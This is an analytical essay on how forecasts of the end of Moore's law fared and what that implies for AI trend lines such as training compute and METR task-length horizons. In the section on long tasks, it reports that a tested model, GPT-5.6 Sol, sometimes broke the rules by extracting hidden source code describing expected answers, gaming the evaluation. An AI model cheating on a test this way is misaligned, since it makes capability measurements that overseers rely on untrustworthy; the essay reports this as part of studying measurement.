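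With a new node every two to three years, the older goal means a fall of 13 to 23 percent a year and the newer one a fall of 5 to 8 percent. Mack's estimate of 17 percent for 2015 fits the older range. But the industry analyst Linley Gwennap told Cross a year later that "from an economic standpoint, Moore's law is over". The two may have meant different things, since Mack estimated the cost of processed silicon, and a customer also pays for the design and the manufacturer's profit.

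Goals don't show what chipmakers actually spend, and chipmakers keep their costs secret. Transistors probably still get cheaper as a process matures and yields improve. It is much less certain whether they are cheaper on a brand-new process than on the previous one.

### Huang and Gelsinger

This uncertainty about cost was behind the argument between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Intel's Pat Gelsinger in September 2022. Huang, who had been declaring Moore's law dead since 2017, said so again while defending the price of a new Nvidia graphics card. His argument was about cost. "A 12-inch wafer is a lot more expensive today", he said.

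Gelsinger, who defended the law within days, was referring to the number of transistors. He too had a commercial interest, since Intel was promising customers a rapid series of new processes. According to TechPowerUp's *Moore's Law Alive and Well, We Will Exhaust the Periodic Table* (2022), he hoped to go from nearly 100 billion transistors per package to a trillion within ten years.

A tenfold increase in ten years is a doubling every three years. Gelsinger's defence of Moore's law assumed a slower rate than Moore's, even though it counted the transistors in whole packages. TechSpot's *Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger says Moore's Law isn't dead* reports that he later admitted the law had not kept up its usual pace. Both men could have been right about the facts.

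### Which versions still hold

The table shows how fast several quantities have grown since around the 2016 forecast. The first three rows compare Nvidia's P100 with Rubin, and the last two compare TSMC's N7 with N2.

| Quantity | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per package, 2016–2026 | 15 to 336 billion | 2.2 years |
| Transistors per die, 2016–2026 | 15 to 168 billion | 2.9 years |
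| Density of the whole die, 2016–2026 | 25 to 210 million per mm² | 3.2 years |
| Logic density, 2018–2025 | 91 to 236 million per mm² | 5.5 years |
| Density of SRAM cells, 2018–2025 | 37 to 57 million bits per mm² | 12 years |

The periods don't match exactly, which explains part of the gap between the third and fourth rows. Nvidia's decade includes the large step to 7 nanometres in 2018, while the logic figures start after it.

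The popular version of Moore's law, that the transistor count doubles about every two years, still roughly holds if a package counts as a chip. On a single piece of silicon, the count now doubles about every three years. Density growth has slowed more, especially at the newest nodes, and on-chip memory has nearly stopped shrinking. Clock speed stopped following the trend two decades ago. Moore's original version from 1965, that packing more components onto a chip makes each of them much cheaper, is the one in doubt.

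## What the wrong and the right forecasts have in common

Most of the failed forecasts were right about a particular limit. Silicon dioxide layers did become too thin to shrink further, and no lens working in air has a numerical aperture above 1. The forecasters mistook the limit of one method for the limit of the whole trend. The best forecasts concerned voltage, where engineers found no practical way around the limit. Forecasts about cost have a more mixed record.

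All this assumes that Moore's law described a steady trend. Some critics doubt that it did, and think people kept the law true by changing what it meant. They have a point about the law's popular versions, but most of the failed forecasts of physical limits were wrong under any version.

### The forecasts side by side

The table includes a forecast from the trade paper EE Times, which ran the headline "Bell tolls for CMOS, with successor nowhere in sight" in May 2002. According to *Moore's Law hitting the wall in 10 years* (Finney, 2002), a mailing-list post from the same week, the article said that the current technology had about ten years left.

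| Forecast | Predicted limit | What it held fixed | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeneisen and Mead, 1972 | Channels of 0.15–0.24 µm | At least 5 nm of silicon dioxide | By about 1982 | Passed in the late 1990s |
| Moore, 1975 | Doubling slows to every two years | Success of CCD memories | About 1980 | Slowed almost at once, to about the forecast rate |
| Lithography experts, 1977 | Optical lines of 1.4 µm | Lens aperture and k₁ | 1980s | Under 0.8 µm by 1991 |
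| Moore, 1995 | Optical lines of 0.18 µm | Finer lines need shorter wavelengths | No date | 37 nm by 2008 |
| Moore, 1995 | Money slows progress | Rising equipment costs | No date | Fewer chipmakers, slower nodes |
| Dennard and colleagues, 1995 | Threshold voltage can't keep falling | Thermal energy of electrons | After 2004 | Supply voltage stalled by about 2005 |
| National Academies, citing Meindl (1995) | Channels of 100 nm | 3 nm of silicon dioxide, evenly spread dopants | No date | 35 nm gates in 2007 |
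| Thompson and colleagues, 1998 | Conventional MOS transistors | Silicon dioxide, leakage when off | 2002 | Oxide stopped thinning in 2003, transistors kept shrinking |
| Roadmap, 1999 | "Red brick wall" at 100 nm | Solutions known in 1999 | 2005 | New insulator in 2007 |
| EE Times, 2002 | End of CMOS scaling | No successor in sight | About 2012 | Fins from 2012, still CMOS |
| Roadmap, 2005 | None, clocks reach 73 GHz | Heat stays manageable | 2020 | 6.2 GHz in 2024 |
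| Roadmap, 2016 | Gates stop shrinking | Cost and layout of existing designs | 2021 | Density still rising, but more slowly |

In the rows on lithography and gate insulators, engineers later changed or did without something the forecaster had assumed would stay the same. Lens makers widened the aperture, chipmakers accepted more leakage, and hafnium replaced silicon dioxide. Moore made this mistake more than once. In 2001 he recalled arguing that the gate insulator would never get thinner than 100 nanometres, and later arguing that it would never get thinner than 10. The EE Times forecast would have been remarkably good if it had covered only flat transistors, which Intel began to replace in 2012.

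Voltage was a harder limit to avoid. According to the National Academies' *Computers of the Future*, transistors that shrink by a factor of *k* at a fixed voltage can switch *k*² times as fast. If designers use all of that speed, heat per unit area rises by a factor of *k*³, or about 2.7 per generation when *k* is 1.4. Better cooling can compensate for one or two such increases, but not many.

Whether a limit holds may depend on whether a substitute exists, and nobody can be sure of that in advance. The voltage limit had a candidate substitute, a transistor that switches by controlling how many electrons tunnel through a barrier. Cross reports that IBM demonstrated one in 2004 and that a University of California team built one in 2015 that worked at 0.1 volts, compared with about 0.7 for ordinary transistors. In 2016 such devices were still too slow for fast chips. Silicon dioxide had no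 proven replacement in 1999 either, but hafnium later worked, whereas the tunnelling transistor so far has not.

A more useful test is how widely a limit applies. The lens aperture of 0.167 described one machine design, whereas the rule that leakage rises tenfold for every 60 millivolts taken off the threshold voltage applies to every ordinary transistor at room temperature, whatever its size. It also matters how many other terms in the formula can be changed. The resolution formula has three terms, and the experts of 1977 treated two of them as nearly fixed. In the leakage formula, temperature is almost the only term that engineers can change. Cooling a chip with liquid nitrogen would cut the 60 millivolts to about 15, but few computer users would want the refrigeration equipment this requires.

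This test isn't perfect. The lowest possible k₁ for a single exposure, 0.25, is as general a limit as the voltage rule, but chipmakers got around it by exposing the wafer twice.

Even the voltage forecast was only about voltage. Anyone who had inferred the end of Moore's law from it would have been wrong too, because transistor counts kept rising. The planners who forecast 73 GHz made the opposite mistake by assuming engineers would find a way around the heat.

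### Forecasts about cost

In 1996 the chip-industry analyst Dan Hutcheson and his father wrote in Scientific American about factories that cost over a billion dollars, a price many people took as a sign that technical barriers were close. In Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*, Hutcheson says factories now cost ten times as much and there is still no economic barrier. The 1996 article also discussed what would follow if the cost per bit of memory began to rise permanently, which Hutcheson says hadn't happened 21 years later.

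The people who worried about factory costs were right that those costs would keep rising, but they underestimated how much chipmakers could afford as sales grew. By the mid-2010s, sales growth had slowed. According to Cross, Intel's revenue in 2015 was only 2 percent higher than in 2011, and a $16 billion factory would have cost nearly a third of its 2015 revenue.

A limit set by cost depends on the size of the market, so it is hard to predict when it will arrive. Moore's 1995 warning about cost has held up well, partly because he didn't attach a year to it. The 2016 roadmap set its limit at 2021, but density kept rising after that.

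### Whether redefinition kept the law true

In 2002, Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the law had no end in sight because it "never was valid". In Tuomi's view, people stretched the claim and chose data to suit it. Moore doesn't seem to have minded the stretching. In *Understanding Moore's Law*, he was reluctant to dwell on the history of his predictions because he "might restrict the definition of Moore's law".

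The early graphs used selective data. Moore's 1975 graph has a few points from the early 1960s and a cluster from the early 1970s, but none from 1965 to 1968. He explained in 1979 that it was hard to find any product from those years that came close to the complexity factories could achieve. Tuomi reports that Moore blamed packages with room for too few connections and the difficulty of designing complex chips that would sell in large numbers. The line for those years therefore shows what chipmakers could have made. By 1979 Moore was calling the curve a limit, and most of the Intel chips he plotted from 1977 and 1978 had between a tenth and a thousandth as many components as the limit allowed.

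Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reused the 1975 graph in *Science* in 1977 and published a simplified version in *Scientific American*. Moore's caption had specified "complex integrated circuits", but Noyce's read only "circuit complexity", so readers could easily think that chips in general had followed the line since 1959. Other writers widely copied Noyce's graphs, which probably did much to spread the idea of an unbroken trend.

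The kind of chip people plotted also changed. By the early 1980s they mostly plotted DRAM, which packs transistors more densely than processors do. When processors became more important, people plotted them too, by total transistor count or even by instructions per second.

Tuomi's figures for Intel processors show how much such choices matter. The transistor count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 of the mid-1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Then Intel moved more memory onto the processor die. A Celeron released in June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a couple of months later had 19 million, mostly because of the added memory. Over short periods, the count can depend more on where Intel put the memory than on how well it could make transistors.

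The date assigned to a chip is also flexible. The 16-kilobit DRAM went on sale in 1976, but shipments peaked around 1983. Moore's original law was about the cheapest chips, so the peak year may be the right one to use, but most graphs use the year of introduction. At one doubling every two years, a seven-year shift changes the expected component count by a factor of 11.

Some versions of the law fail badly. Tuomi calculates that doubling every 18 months from 2,250 transistors in 1971 would give almost 1.5 billion by 2000, while Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million. The 2001 roadmap nevertheless defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, although it assumed a doubling every three years in its own near-term forecasts for processors. The claim that the price of computing halves every 18 months also fails badly. In one set of estimates that Tuomi cites, quality-adjusted prices of desktop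 computers halved about every 50 months from 1976 to 1989 and every 24 months in the late 1990s. Another estimate gives 53 months for the late 1990s, and Tuomi concludes that nobody knows how to measure such prices properly.

But the two-year version of the law gives 52 million transistors for 2000, only 24 percent too many after 29 years, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the law was never valid. Tuomi shows only the weaker claim that growth was irregular and that people misquoted the law.

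The futurist Ray Kurzweil published a reply defending exponential growth. Kurzweil has long argued that the amount of computation a dollar buys has grown exponentially since about 1900, through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and chips. If so, Moore's law is one stretch of a longer trend, and its exact wording matters less. But computation per dollar is a different measure from transistors per chip, so this argument is a poor answer to the complaint that people keep changing the measure.

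### How steady the growth was

Using one measure and one type of chip gives a fairer test. In a sample of 43 DRAM chips from five generations, from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months. An exponential curve accounts for 76 percent of the variation. That supports the trend, but individual chips can still fall well above or below the curve.

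Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, studied the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, first from Fairchild and then from Intel. They first fitted an exponential curve whose rate changed once, in the early 1970s. Transistors per chip doubled every 14 months before the change and every 25 months after it, which is close to Moore's two estimates. Density doubled more slowly, every 17 months and then every 33, because chips were also getting bigger.

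The density data stray from that curve in a systematic way, and every point since 1999 lies above it. Burg and Ausubel got a better fit with a series of S-shaped waves, each of the form

density = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − τ)))

where *K* is the level at which the wave flattens out, *r* sets how fast it rises and *τ* is its midpoint. They identify six waves. In each, density rose at least tenfold within about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. *The real cost of sequencing* describes long exponential trends in general this way, as a series of technologies that each improve quickly and then level off.

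Burg and Ausubel compared the models using a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better. The exponential curve scored −26 and the six waves −46. I would not put much weight on there being exactly six waves, because each wave has three parameters, there is only one data point a year, and the procedure for finding the waves favoured flat stretches. Any single company's best chip will also improve in steps, because new manufacturing processes arrive every few years. Still, pauses of three years or more are longer than the usual gap between new processes, so growth was probably less even than it looks on the famous graphs.

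Uneven growth can still have a stable average. A tenfold increase every nine years, roughly one wave and its pause, works out to a doubling every 33 months. That rate matches the smooth curve from the 1970s onwards.

Burg and Ausubel also speculated that density might level off after one or two more waves. Another wave seems to have come. Nvidia's Rubin is 24 times as dense as Intel's Ivy Bridge of 2012, although comparing chips from different companies is risky. EEJournal also reports that the Intel 4 process doubled the density of its predecessor, Intel 7. It is not yet clear whether density will now level off.

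### What survives under one definition

Moore's law can be taken to mean only that the number of transistors on a single die of a leading processor grows exponentially. That number doubled every 2.0 years from Intel's 4004 of 1971 to Nvidia's P100 of 2016, and every 2.9 years from the P100 to one of Rubin's two dies. The switch to Nvidia's much larger chips makes little difference over four decades, since ending the first period with Ivy Bridge, an ordinary PC processor, gives 2.1 years.

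Exponential growth has continued for more than half a century, though not at a constant rate. For the last ten years, the measured rate depends more on how the law is defined. Intel's *Press Kit* acknowledges that delivering on the law "looks a lot different today", and counting all the silicon in a package shortens the recent doubling time from 2.9 years to 2.2.

The failed forecasts of physical limits are wrong under any definition of Moore's law, because they were about specific lengths and densities. Rubin is far denser than Hoeneisen and Mead's maximum, and factories used light to print lines much finer than 1.4 micrometres.

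The growth also took more and more work. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) divided the research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers by the wages of highly skilled workers to estimate how many researchers it could pay for. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. They assume that transistor counts kept doubling every two years, so each researcher in 2014 contributed about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971. Their most conservative estimate is one-eighth. If growth in fact slowed, each researcher's contribution fell even further. But some of the research went into improvements that a transistor count misses, such as lower power use, so the figures may overstate how much harder the doubling itself became. Either way, growth would probably have slowed long ago if companies had kept research spending at its 1971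 level.

### Which forecasts people remember

Nobody has a complete list of forecasts about Moore's law, so nobody knows what share came true. Writers tend to collect the ones that failed. *Moore's Law*, a 2012 Scientific American article, cites a 1997 New York Times headline about transistors nearing physical limits, a 2005 Slate article called "The End of Moore's Law", and a prediction by the chief executive of the memory company SanDisk that the industry would hit a "brick wall" in 2014. Hutcheson gives his own record on Moore's law as 38 to 0 but doesn't list the 38 cases.

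Some forecasts on such lists seem more accurate now than they once did. Scientific American also includes a 2009 forecast by Carl Anderson of IBM that exponential growth would last only another generation or two, and then only for high-end chips. Density growth has slowed since then, so Anderson may have been partly right.

Failed promises of progress attract less attention than failed predictions of the end. The same article reports that Intel planned to reach 5 nanometres in 2019. Intel's 10-nanometre process, two generations earlier on that plan, did not reach volume production until that year. The pessimists would look less foolish if lists of failed forecasts included such promises.

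Cross quotes a joke by Peter Lee of Microsoft Research that the number of people predicting the death of Moore's law doubles every two years. If that were true, half of all predictions would be less than two years old, and only about 3 percent would be more than ten years old. Most would be too recent to judge, and the failures people cite would come from the small share that are old.

Moore's law is also a biased example, because it is famous for having lasted. Suppose 32 technologies each start on an exponential trend, and each trend has a 50 percent chance of ending in any decade. On average, one of them will last 50 years. It will look very reliable, but its chance of lasting another decade will still be 50 percent. Real trends differ in how durable they are, so a long run is some evidence of durability, but less than it seems to someone who has only heard of the survivor. In 1975 Moore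 also described exponential growth in wafer size, which didn't last and never became a famous law.

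## Two AI trend lines: training compute and task length

The two AI trends that people most often compare with Moore's law are training compute and time horizon. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long skilled people take to do them. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) charts both against Moore's law. It gives a doubling time of five to six months for training compute between 2010 and 2024, and about seven months for time horizon.

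Training compute is an input, which companies can raise by paying for more chips. Time horizon is an attempt to measure what the resulting models can do, which is much harder.

### More chips, better chips and longer runs

The research group Epoch AI tracks the training compute of hundreds of models. Its *Data on AI Models* puts growth since 2010 at 4.4x a year. Among the largest models, Epoch AI found that growth slowed to 4.2x a year after about 2018. For the largest language models since 2020, it estimates 5x a year, with a range of 4x to 6x. The uncertainties overlap, and at all three rates compute doubles every five or six months. The largest training run in the language-model estimate is Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Newer models have probably used more, but their makers rarely publish the figure.

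Moore split the growth in components per chip into separate causes, and training compute splits in a similar way:

training compute = number of chips × useful speed of each chip × length of the run

Epoch AI compares the logarithms of the yearly growth rates to see how much each factor contributes. The number of chips has probably contributed the most since 2018. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth to longer training runs, which leaves less than a third for better chips. For comparison, if compute grew 4.2x a year, chips that doubled in speed every two years would supply 24 percent of the growth.

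Most of the remaining growth in compute comes from higher spending. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs has risen 2.4x a year since 2016. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 60 percent of the growth in compute. The paper projects that the largest runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. At the same rate, they would cost a trillion dollars about eight years later, so this source of growth can't last long.

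Spending hasn't slowed yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, although these totals presumably include the cost of running models for customers as well as training them.

### How METR measures task length

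METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a person needs for it, so that the measure would have a more obvious meaning than a test score.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result. METR pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to complete the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It uses an estimate for any task without a reliable time. An AI agent, a model with tools for running code, then attempts each task several times.

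The next step is to fit a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time. The formula in METR (2026), a review of the method's assumptions, is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the agent's 50 percent time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80 percent horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). With a *β* of 0.6, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of one hour has an 80 percent horizon of only six minutes.

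A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

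Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. METR itself warns against this reading. Its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and the people it times on them know as little about the project as a new hire would.

### How fast the horizon has grown

METR first found that task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 METR (2026) released new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170. The last column of the table converts the new doubling times into yearly growth.

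| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth seems to have sped up, but how much depends on the tasks. The revision lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which steepened the line without any new models. The long-run figure stayed the same partly because METR reused its old estimates for pre-2023 models.

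Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a median forecast, made in January 2026, of a 24-hour horizon at the end of the year. Less than two months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative.

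### Few tasks at the long end

The 12-hour estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's revised set contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of them. None was longer than 30 hours. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to about a quarter.

The table shows how other reasonable choices would change the estimate for Opus 4.6, according to METR's March review. The ranges in the third and fourth rows come from applying METR's percentages to the 12-hour figure.

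| Change to the analysis | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours |
| Treat every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task | 10 to 11 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | About 8 hours, possibly 5 to 12 |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |

In the last row, a better record produces a shorter horizon, which seems paradoxical. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which keeps the predicted success rate high on long tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length.

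Errors in measuring how long humans take matter most for the longest tasks. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. With this much variation, a task that looks unusually long is often one whose length METR has overestimated.

In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The next month it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes broke the rules, for instance by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. These results can't show whether models have passed Cotra's 24 hours.

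There is other evidence that AI models can do some very long tasks. The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* cites a test in which Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task Epoch AI believed would take a human engineer weeks.

### What the critics found

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to include uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people half as long as METR estimates, every horizon falls by half and the slope stays the same. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if METR's strongest professionals tend to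 work on the hardest tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not check.

Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. For AI models, 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a problem for O'Neill and colleagues, who treat a model as three times more capable when its task length triples.

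Critics also doubt that the trend applies to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work grew as fast as those on METR's tasks, doubling every 131 days, they would lag by less than two years. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026, so the gap was widening.

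METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Even there, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

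### What scaling laws predict

Much of the confidence in larger training runs comes from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of data and compute used to train it. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its error, or loss, is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

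In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*. Their own model, with 70 billion values and 1.4 trillion tokens, has a predicted loss of 1.94. Making both numbers ten times larger takes 100 times the compute and lowers the loss to 1.81. In terms of probability, the model's typical guess for the correct next token rises from 14 to 16 percent, and even an infinitely large model with infinite data would reach only 18 percent.

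Diminishing returns are therefore part of the scaling law, and reports of them don't show that it has failed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts the regularity of scaling laws among the inputs with real predictive value. But the formula contains no dates, so forecasting the loss for 2028 also requires forecasting how much compute companies will buy by then. The formula also doesn't predict what a model with a loss of 1.81 can do. A small improvement in average prediction could make no difference to a programmer, or it could mean the model now gets every step of a long proof right.

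### Forecasts that progress would hit a wall

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that larger pretraining runs were giving leading AI companies smaller gains than they had hoped for. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

The reports may have been right about pretraining. Greenblatt noted in August 2025 that several companies had trained models with much more compute than GPT-4, without any very large jumps. But overall progress didn't stop. METR's estimates of task length rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later.

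Much of this improvement came from reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses more computation for each question. Companies also gave models tools, so an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again.

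Longer reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because models have also improved without it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the OpenAI model without letting it write down any reasoning, and estimated that its horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had not expected a 30-minute horizon until the end of the decade.

In a second forecast, Epoch AI researchers said in 2022 that high-quality text would run out before 2026. In 2024 they moved the date for public human-written text to between 2026 and 2032. Running out would matter because, under the scaling law, the loss can't fall below about 1.85 if the data stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, however large the model.

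The first date has passed and models are still improving. Developers now train on synthetic data generated by other models, and reinforcement learning depends more on problems and a way to check the answers than on new text. The later forecast's date is still six years away. Companies keep their training data secret, so it is hard to tell how close they are to using up human-written text.

Electricity was the third supposed limit. In 2024 Epoch AI considered it the tightest constraint on training runs up to 2030, but still expected enough power for single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts. By early 2026 it listed a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that drew about 1.1 gigawatts, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it in computing capacity. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

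Electrical power hasn't stopped the trend yet, but it might. Suppose the largest site's computing power grows 2.4x a year and chips do 1.4x as much work per watt each year. The site's electrical power then has to grow 1.7x a year, from 1.1 gigawatts to more than 9 in four years. Companies could spread a training run over several sites, which would ease local limits but not reduce the total power needed.

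*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) also forecast a wall, using a scaling law. It converted loss into scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and the curve levels off near 95 percent. At 10²⁵ operations, ten times more compute adds about 12 percentage points, and at 10²⁷ it adds less than one. The paper used only two models to set the curve. More importantly, scores on any test must level off as they approach 100 percent, even if models keep getting better at things the test doesn't cover. METR's task-length estimate more than doubled between Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

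Shukla limited the claim to scaling alone, and expected progress to come from further training after pretraining and from letting models think for longer, both of which companies were already doing.

### Whether AI has switched mechanisms

Training compute still grows because companies buy more and better chips and run them for longer. Its growth has not switched from one mechanism to another, as progress in chips did.

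The case for a switch in methods is stronger for time horizon. When pretraining gave smaller gains, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning supplied more of the improvement, much as immersion lithography kept the lines on chips getting finer when moving to shorter wavelengths proved difficult. But pretraining continued, and reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, so the new methods added to pretraining more than they replaced it.

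Moore's law and the task-length trend also differ in what they measure. A transistor counts as one transistor whichever machine printed it. A program can check the results of METR's original tasks, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. This new mechanism may therefore have raised the measured trend more than it raised general ability. The weaker results on judgment and on work inside AI companies fit this explanation. If it is right, reinforcement learning was a mechanism switch for checkable software tasks and perhaps only a partial one for everything else.

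Some of the gain may also be temporary. If reinforcement learning starts at 1 percent of a company's training compute, raising its share to half multiplies the compute used for it 50-fold without any increase in the total, but the company can't do this again. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January revision, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning will by then take up a sizable share of compute.

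### How a compute slowdown would delay longer tasks

Training runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020, but they can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI thinks that runs of more than about nine months are a poor use of money, because a company that waits can start with better chips and methods and may finish with a better model. On current trends, the longest runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029.

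After that, training compute can grow only as fast as the computing power companies devote to a run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts this growth at about 2.4x a year. The world's stock of Nvidia computing power grows 2.3x a year, so the largest runs can't grow much faster than that for long without taking an ever larger share of it.

A rough calculation shows what this could do to the time horizon. Assume that the logarithm of the horizon rises in proportion to the logarithm of whatever drives progress. Then

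new doubling time = old doubling time × ln(old growth) / ln(new growth)

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists three drivers of AI progress: training compute grows 4.5x a year, better algorithms contribute another 3x, and improvements after pretraining contribute roughly 3x more. The table starts from a task horizon that doubles every 131 days and cuts the growth of compute from 4.5x to 2.4x a year. The last column shows the extra time needed for a tenfold increase in the horizon, which would take 14 months without the slowdown.

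| What drives the horizon | New doubling time | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 225 days | 10 months |
| Compute and algorithms | 173 days | 5 months |
| Compute, algorithms and later improvements | 158 days | 3 months |

The cut to 2.4x is on the pessimistic side. Dividing 4.5 by 1.4 leaves growth of 3.2x, which would shorten the delay in the first row to about four months. Epoch AI's estimates aren't exactly consistent because they cover different models and years.

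The main uncertainty is whether algorithms would keep improving at the same rate. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so slower growth in compute could slow algorithms too and move the answer towards the first row. But AI now does some of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. Outsiders can't check this well, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. AIs that do research also need chips to run on, so a shortage of compute would limit them as well.

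## Whether Moore's law is a reason to trust AI trend lines

Nobody can say for certain which methods will keep AI improving at its recent pace. Some people take this as a sign that progress will soon stall, and the history of chips gives a reason to disagree:

1. Moore's law outlasted many expert explanations of why it had to stop.
2. When the experts wrote, the method that would keep it going was often unknown or unproven.
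3. AI trends resemble Moore's law in the ways that matter here.
4. So not knowing what will sustain an AI trend is only weak evidence that the trend will end.

The argument from Moore's law is a good response to people who conclude that AI progress will stop because there is no obvious next step. It is much less useful for predicting how fast AI will improve, or for how long.

Suppose a forecaster is 70 percent confident that a trend will last another five years, then learns that experts see no successor to its current methods. If experts see no successor for 80 percent of the trends that last and 95 percent of those that stop, the forecaster's confidence should become

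(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 66 percent

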